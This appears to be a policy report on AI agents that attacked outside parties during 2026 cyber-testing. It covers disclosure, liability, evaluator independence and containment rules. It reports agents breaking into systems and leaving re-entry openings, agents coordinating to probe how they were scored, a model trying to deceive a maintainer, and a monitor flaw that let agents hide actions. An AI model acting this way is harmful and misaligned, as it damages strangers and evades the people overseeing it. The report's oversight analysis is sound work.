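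The weekend's delay was short compared with the months in which nobody noticed the break-ins, but a stolen password can remain usable until its owner changes it. A tester or developer should therefore send a first warning as soon as it identifies a victim, even if it doesn't yet know why the test went wrong.

The warning also has to cover what the agent changed. Two of Anthropic's models had changed the systems they attacked in ways that would make it easier to get in again. A company told only that its passwords had been stolen might change them and leave such an opening in place.

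A platform can reach people whom a tester knows only by username. AISI's agents had mostly approached individuals on GitHub. Before publishing, AISI told GitHub what had happened and worked with it to notify the users the agents had contacted.

### Who told whom about Irregular's environment

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins searching its transcripts and stops its cyber evaluations |
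| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and contacts the victims |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI that its models had an incident too |
| Late July | By this time, Irregular has told the other affected developers, including Google |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its report |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its statement |
| 5 August | Meta confirms its case after The Information reports it |
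| 7 August | The Record reports that Irregular won't say whether the fault affected other clients |
| Mid-August | Irregular publishes its own account |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses its fourth incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms its case after the Wall Street Journal asks about it |

In Anthropic's case, the developer found the incidents and told Irregular, although the headline on Constantin's article credits Irregular with telling all four developers. Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* covers the September disclosure.

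Irregular says it timed its account to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", out of respect for their processes. That is hard to reconcile with Google's case, which became public about a month later. Irregular knew of the case in early August, when a reporter asked whether the fault had affected anyone besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that a spokesperson cited the continuing investigation and declined to go into details. Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, and a tester that exposes a customer risks losing that customer. But it could probably have said, without naming anyone, that the list was incomplete.

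Google had known since July. According to the Wall Street Journal report that Willison quotes, Google's reason for staying silent was that Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified a company as real. AISI also found no evidence of harm, yet it published a week after its alert. AISI's approach is better because other testers can look for the same fault only if they hear about it. A rule that exempts harmless incidents also lets the company judge whether there was harm, even though disclosure would embarrass it.

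### A contract right to look back

Irregular warned OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. A commentary in SC Media proposes that contracts should require such warnings. It says most contracts require notice only of problems in the customer's own engagement, such as a leak of its data or an unauthorised act by its model. A customer whose models had run in an open environment without attacking anyone might therefore receive no warning.

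Under the proposal, a tester that found a serious fault during one customer's test would have to tell every other customer whose runs had used the faulty setup. The notice would list the affected runs and their dates, the control that failed, any outside network activity, and the evidence the tester had and hadn't examined. Each customer could also ask the tester to check that customer's past runs for the same fault and report the result.

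Suppose a small developer buys 3,000 test runs in May. In July, while working for another client, the tester discovers that one version of its environment was connected to the internet. It checks its records and finds that 400 of the developer's runs used that version. If each transcript takes ten minutes to read, the developer can review those 400 in about 67 hours, whereas reading all 3,000 would take 500.

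This works only if the tester keeps the dated record that SC Media recommends for every run. The environment version and network rules show whether a run had the fault. The list of targets helps identify outsiders whom the agent may have reached. If the record also notes whether customers shared the environment, the tester can tell whether a fault in one customer's test could have affected another's. Without this record, the tester may find that its logs have expired, or that someone changed a setting without noting which runs used it.

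The record has to contain the network rules actually in force. If Irregular had recorded only its intended settings, the open tests would have appeared isolated. Checking the connection and recording the result would avoid that error.

The proposal conflicts with the common security advice to destroy test data when an engagement ends. Anthropic found its fourth incident more than six months after it happened, and couldn't have done so if the transcripts had been deleted. A tester can keep the configuration records for years at little risk, because they needn't contain the model's outputs. The transcripts are more sensitive, but the contract could let the developer keep them for a fixed period, such as a year, while the tester deletes its own copy.

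### Searching past runs

An organisation that finds one incident has to check whether it has missed others. In August, while gathering material for an outside review by METR, Anthropic noticed that its first internal search had skipped some transcripts.

In Anthropic's wider search of 481 million transcripts, a scan first flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. Scanning so widely reduced the risk of skipping a whole set again. But the review relied on Claude to judge other Claude models' behaviour, which is a reason for outsiders to check a sample.

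AISI also said in August that it was auditing its past evaluations. METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. METR's result is encouraging, but Anthropic's experience shows how much an initial scan can miss.

### What outsiders can check

| | Anthropic | AISI | Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
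| Dates | Days of the search, discovery and notices; months of the earliest incidents | Dates of the behaviour, the alert and the halt | The date of Anthropic's disclosure, but none for its own discovery or repair |
| Counts | At first 3 incidents in 6 of 141,006 runs, later 4 in 7 runs | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs, broken down by model | "A handful" of cases, in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations |
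| Named causes | Open connection, unclear prompt and missed checks; later, the models' reasoning and recklessness | Persistent agents, faulty prompts, open internet, no live monitor, no explicit ban | Unintended internet access, and a fictional name that matched a real domain |
| Remedies | Requirements for testers, more monitoring, METR review | Network controls, live monitoring, METR review | More manual review, repeated name checks, an internal team to challenge assumptions, a white paper without a date |

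Irregular's account drew the strongest criticism. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". Irregular gave no dates for its corrective measures, named nobody responsible for them and set no criteria for judging whether they had worked.

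This criticism is fair. Irregular's rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000, for instance, could describe one incident or dozens, because Irregular doesn't say how many simulations it ran. Its duty of confidentiality may explain why it left out customers' details, but not why it left out the dates when its own connection opened and closed. In November, Bloomberg found that Lahav had still disclosed few technical details.

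Some of the other objections are weaker. Woodward thought Irregular contradicted itself by claiming a single underlying issue while remarking that internet access was involved in many recent incidents at several organisations. The remark could also refer to the incidents at AISI and in OpenAI's own test, which had different causes. Irregular said in its post that it made sure the victims had been told, although The Record wrote that it didn't say whether they had.

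AISI's and Anthropic's remedies are easier to check, though only in part. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, but readers cannot verify this. Anthropic released the full Mythos 5 transcript from the PyPI attack, so outsiders can check Anthropic's interpretation of that case. It held back the other transcripts in July to protect the victims.

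Reports published quickly can include claims that later have to be withdrawn. Anthropic published its first report six days after it found the incidents. The company's later paper, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed. AISI published nearly as quickly, but it wrote that it couldn't yet be certain what its agents had understood, and it examined that question in a separate report in October. An early report can follow AISI's example by giving dates, counts and effects, and leaving the model's motives for later.

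### METR's investigations

METR's August report on the Hugging Face break-in shows what outside investigators can learn in a short time. According to noze, METR worked unpaid at OpenAI's offices for six days. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the software that scored them worked.

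METR's agreement with Anthropic gives METR more time, initially eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which lets it look for cases that Anthropic missed. It may also question employees, who have permission to share confidential information. Anthropic's plan in July also included letting METR run the models.

AISI also planned for METR to review its incident, but was still settling the scope in August. METR already works with AISI, so this review would be less independent than one by an organisation with no ties to it. AISI and Anthropic published their own follow-up studies on 23 October, but these can't replace an outside review, because AISI ran the test and Anthropic built the model.

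A search on 4 December 2026 found no published METR findings on either the Anthropic or the AISI incidents. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, they ended in early November. METR published a report about Anthropic on 5 November, but it covers the company's use of AI to speed up its own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

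That report does show how redactions could limit what an incident review publishes. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. Anthropic could make the same argument if METR traced an incident to how the company trains its models.

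The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. The investigators would establish which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it deceived anyone or cooperated with other agents, and whether it might have done something worse. They would then look for the cause in the model's training, which requires access to training data. Anthropic's search for the origin of its models' biased reasoning found no single root cause, so a second team with the same data would be useful.

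### Who could be liable?

Nobody has established who is legally responsible for the break-ins. The Record reported in August that it was unclear whether police or regulators had opened investigations, and neither Irregular nor its customers would say whether any victim was considering legal action. Some inquiries have begun. Senator Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta about its case, and Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI identified its own models as the source of the attack. In October, an OpenAI executive appeared before Australia's parliament after a breach involving Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, but that breach didn't happen during an outside test.

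The Record raises the possibility of criminal liability under computer-misuse laws. Proving intent would be the main obstacle to a prosecution. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, the accused must have known that the access was unauthorised, and the main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intentional access. A court can't convict a model, and nothing published suggests that anyone at Irregular, AISI or the developers meant to attack a stranger. A tester that learned its environment was open and launched more runs anyway would have a much weaker defence.

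Victims could more easily bring a civil claim. They had no contract with the tester or the developer, so they would probably have to argue negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. In the Irregular cases, they could make that argument against both companies. Irregular ran the environment with the open connection, while Anthropic supplied a model with its misuse classifiers switched off and wrongly told it in the prompt that it had no internet access. Anthropic has accepted that both companies missed checks. It said it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, but presented this as part of a blameless review, not as an admission of liability.

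The victim would still have to prove what the agent did, using evidence that the defendants mostly hold. Lowenstein Sandler warns that this can affect later proceedings, as well as decisions about whether a breach occurred and when to report it. According to The Record, the theft of live data also creates legal risks for the victim under British and European data-protection law, because the victim would normally have to report such a breach to a regulator. It can't do that if it doesn't know about the breach.

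The contract between the developer and the tester would largely decide which of them pays. If it required isolation, the developer could argue that Irregular had broken it, though this would be harder to prove if the two companies had never agreed on internet access. Lahav's later statement that the isolation controls weren't set up as intended would help a customer's claim. But the contracts aren't public, and they may limit what either side can recover.

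In AISI's case, GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions violated its terms of service, but an agent opened the accounts and accepted those terms, and no court has decided whether they would bind AISI. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had no agreement with AISI or Anthropic. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to require their AI suppliers to report incidents that reach them from a supplier's environment, but an unpaid programmer has no supplier contract to which such a requirement could be added.

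## Which rules bind testing organisations?

Laws against hacking apply to testing organisations as they do to everyone else, but few rules specify how a tester must contain a dangerous model. Most rules on outside testing cover who may test, what testers may see and what they must disclose. Anthropic, a developer, makes the clearest public demands for isolation, monitoring and an automatic stop in the practices it asks of its testers.

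### Laws and official codes

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. The Act provides for access through a programming interface and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. A draft implementing rule would also cover the model's weights, the infrastructure the model runs on, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The institute welcomes the draft partly because it would leave less to dispute in court.

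These powers belong to the Commission. A private tester such as METR could use them only if the Commission appointed it to do an official evaluation, so it couldn't demand access for a test of its own.

To get access to models for their own tests, private testers have to rely on the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which gives them a reason to let testers in. Testers don't sign the code, so it places no direct duties on them.

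Two California laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 deal with the testers themselves, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. One establishes standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and the other creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom also assembled a group of experts, who were due to recommend in November whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to admit embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate AI audit. Jefferson Public Radio reports no requirement for secure test environments, although the standards for verification organisations would be an obvious place for one.

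The Frontier Act, proposed in Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law. Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement in favour of independent evaluations, but the statement creates no legal duty.

Governments can also sue after something goes wrong. California sued OpenAI in November, and Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, and the Hugging Face case came from OpenAI's own testing. But if the state won, developers would have a strong reason to contain their tests better, even without a new statute.

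### Voluntary standards and pledges

Six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The testing organisations aren't parties to the accord, and nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI describes the accord as an agreement to independent assessments of its safety controls, and says that its new programme of embedded assessors supports its commitments under it.

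The Frontier Model Forum describes how outside assessors can help a developer measure what a model can do and check whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI says it wants such assessments to validate its safety claims and expose its blind spots. Both documents are about the purpose of testing, and neither requires a developer to hire outside assessors.

Testing organisations' own industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum, publishes a voluntary standard called AEF-1. In September, it released an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks developers to admit outside assessors on specific terms. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes general principles for reporting results, meant to make evaluations easier to interpret and compare.

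The table compares the main rules, starting with the statutes.

| Rule | Force | Main subject | Isolation, monitoring or stop conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Statute | Official evaluations, among much else | None in the access provisions |
| California's 2026 laws | Statute | Standards for verification organisations, registry of evaluators | None reported |
| EU code of practice | Official code, for developers that sign | "Appropriate" access for evaluators, among other duties | None in the access provisions |
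| OpenAI's published contract excerpts | Contract | Confidentiality, authorised use, publication | None |
| Anthropic's practices for testers | Commitment that a developer asks of its testers | Cyber tests with reduced safeguards | All three |
| Australian Signals Directorate guidance | Voluntary guidance | Security of test environments | Advice on securing the environment |
| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard | Independence, access, disclosure | None reported |
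| The Forum's September letter | Public appeal | Independence, access, transparency | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | Internal controls, outside auditors | None reported |

Most of these rules address an older concern, that developers will hide problems or pressure the people who look for them. Anthropic's practices respond to the summer's incidents, but they apply only to tests of its own models. Irregular could therefore be required to isolate a test for one customer but be free to leave another customer's test connected to the internet.

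### Who chooses the tester, and who pays

The developer usually chooses the tester, decides what it may see, and can refuse to invite it back. It often pays the tester too. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's new laws, said to Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". She wondered what they were leaving out of their reports to keep their access and contracts.

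Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this with the market for bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She thinks companies and governments should pool money to pay evaluators, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Tech Policy Press published a similar plan for an industry fund, modelled on TÜV, the German inspection bodies that began by inspecting steam boilers.

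A pooled fund would stop a developer from cutting off the income of a tester that criticises it, but the developer could still refuse to let the tester in. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its new assessment there, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they get any further access they request. To prevent both problems, someone other than the developer would have to control admission as well as payment, and so far only governments have the power to arrange that.

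### AEF-1 and its loopholes

AEF-1 is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for testers to fill in. Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the tester. The tester must disclose relevant conflicts of interest and state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or one of its direct competitors. METR and Transluce were among the first to use AEF-1.

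In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the question about employment because it covers only the present. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist accurately recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks in its report, as AEF-1's general clause on conflicts of interest would require, but the checklist wouldn't have prompted a less careful tester to mention them.

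In another of his cases, METR's checklist did omit a researcher's previous job at OpenAI. The researcher had recently moved to METR and worked on its report evaluating OpenAI. Adding a question about recent jobs and pending offers would fix this with almost no effort.

Bak-Coleman also notes that the rule against control by the developer doesn't cover control by its competitors. His example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models and will assess OpenAI's. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't rule out the assessment. Bak-Coleman accepts that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

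Other gaps are harder to close. He argues that AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues, that testers' donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that the standard can't address a tester's hope of future access. Disclosing this hope would achieve little, because every tester that wants to come back would have to disclose the same thing.

He calls the evaluations "clearly captured", but these cases show only that testers have ties to developers, not that those ties led anyone to soften a finding.

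The Forum's September letter, which came out before Bak-Coleman's criticism, goes beyond the AEF-1 clauses he quotes. Its signatories, who include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, want evaluators that no frontier AI company owns or governs, including the developer's competitors. They also want evaluators to have no other significant business with these companies and no payment that depends on the findings. Under their terms, developers could not retaliate against an evaluator over an unflattering result by suing it or leaving it without funds. These are good answers to several of Bak-Coleman's objections, but the letter has even less force than AEF-1 because its signatories only ask developers to accept the terms.

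### Which embedded evaluators have started work

The letter also asks for the same access as a developer's highly privileged employees have. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a reason for such access besides the danger of harm before release. Many risks depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent, and a tester can't examine these procedures by querying a model.

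| Assessor and developer | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents | Ran from 21 July to 11 August |
| METR at Anthropic | How far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, among other subjects | Access in October, report on 5 November |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch faults such as deception | Six weeks, due to start in early December |
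| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Four months, no start date announced |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Agreement announced on 16 November |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Agreement announced on 16 November |

CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that, for the finished project at OpenAI, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and a possible way for OpenAI's programming agents to get around security restrictions. Testers who only sent prompts to a model would have been unlikely to find either. OpenAI told the researchers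 it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on that project, and the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed to let OpenAI remove sensitive information, and they couldn't independently disclose what it had removed.

The newer agreements are better in this respect. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to let the group publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Readers may still not see all the evidence, but they should be able to tell where some is missing.

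The access is still narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce writes that its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. It can't publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, although the unredacted findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

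Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values conversations with employees because assessors learn from them what they are missing. OpenAI replied in the same report that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

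The magazine Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that a truly independent investigation wouldn't leave the developer with the final say over so much of what assessors may examine. OpenAI has good reason to check who the assessors are, because AI companies worry that assessors could take secrets to rivals. Choosing which employees they may interview is much harder to defend, because the employees who know about a problem may not be among those OpenAI chooses.

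Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined. The confirmation rule is a reasonable protection against rumour, but it can also let OpenAI keep an accurate account out of the report.

The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four projects but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work for OpenAI, whose researchers are the main audience for its findings. As announced, none of the projects examines whether OpenAI's test environments are properly isolated. A second METR project would look at OpenAI's monitors again, but the two organisations had not yet agreed on its scope.

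Assessors and developers are also setting rules for themselves. Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from evaluations of that developer, and shares sensitive information with as few people as practical. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and a procedure for disputes. A cooling-off period may close part of the gap that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1, though it also helps OpenAI keep secrets from competitors.

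### How much an audit can guarantee

Even an independent assessor may have to rely on claims from the developer that it can't check. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show readers how far an audit relied on the company it examined. These differ from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what a tester may see or do.

At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the developer and can mainly report on a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential material, relies less on the developer's statements and looks at the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out that the developer had deceived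 it about anything important.

Suppose a developer claims that its monitor covers every agent inside the company. At a low level, an auditor might read the monitor's documentation and test it on a few examples. At a higher level, the auditor would search the company's systems for agents that the monitor misses and interview the staff who run them. At the highest level, the auditor would also have to show that nobody had hidden a group of agents or altered the logs. Each level requires more access and time, and nobody yet has a reliable method for the highest.

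The paper also proposes ways to supervise the auditors. Standard terms of engagement would prevent developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between developers and auditors. An "auditor of auditors" could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and governments would approve its standards. It would be modelled on the PCAOB, the US body that oversees the accountants who audit public companies. Several of the paper's many authors work for testing organisations, which would gain work if developers had to undergo more audits, but strict supervision would also burden those organisations.

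The scheme covers the safety of developers and the quality of audits, so it would need an addition to protect outsiders from the tests. An accreditation body could require testers to prove that their environment is isolated before they run dangerous tests. The paper also recommends legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. If containment became one of those practices, a tester that neglected it would lose the protection.

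### Should containment be compulsory?

The best reason for a legal duty is that testing can harm people who had no chance to choose a careful tester or negotiate a contract, such as a stranger whose account an agent deletes. Developers can demand containment from their testers, as Anthropic does, but they also want results before a launch and may be tempted to accept weaker precautions. If the law set a common minimum, a tester couldn't lose a customer by insisting on a proper check.

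The main burden would fall on small testers. A non-profit with five employees probably couldn't have an engineer on duty every night, though a company with 50 might. If the smallest groups stopped testing, developers would rely more on larger commercial firms that they pay, and outside testing would become less independent.

Exempting small testers would be a poor solution, because an agent can do as much damage from a small organisation's machines as from a large one's. The law could instead cover only tests that require containment, mainly those that give a capable agent tools to attack systems while its safeguards are reduced. A group that only asks a model written questions about biology would not be covered, because it has no agent to contain. Small testers could also use AISI's free sandboxing software, or run their agents in an environment that the developer or a government institute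 maintains.

Fixing the rules too early is also a risk. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* contrasts AI with nuclear energy, which has recognised international guidelines and national regulators. AI had no broadly accepted benchmarks for safe outside evaluation when the paper came out in 2025. Expert opinion on containment has changed quickly since then, as AISI's reversal on open internet access shows.

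A law can allow for this by requiring a result and leaving the method open. AISI's July test would have complied with a law that only required virtual machines, yet its agents attacked strangers. A duty to show that no machine in the test can contact an unapproved address would have applied to both that test and Irregular's, and would remain useful if testers adopted a better kind of sandbox.

Testers might also do the minimum, as Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, warned in his interview with Jefferson Public Radio. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, which he co-wrote, cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools. That law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A containment law could fail in the same way if a tester could comply by checking the agent's own machine but not the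 others in the exercise. Inspectors could guard against that by trying to open a forbidden connection from every machine.

On balance, there is a strong case for a short list of minimum legal requirements: verified isolation, a monitor that can stop a run, and a duty to tell victims and other customers about serious faults. Voluntary standards can supply the details because they are quicker to revise than laws. The legal requirements should also cover developers' own tests. The Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test, and a law that applied only to outside testers would encourage developers to keep their most dangerous tests in-house.
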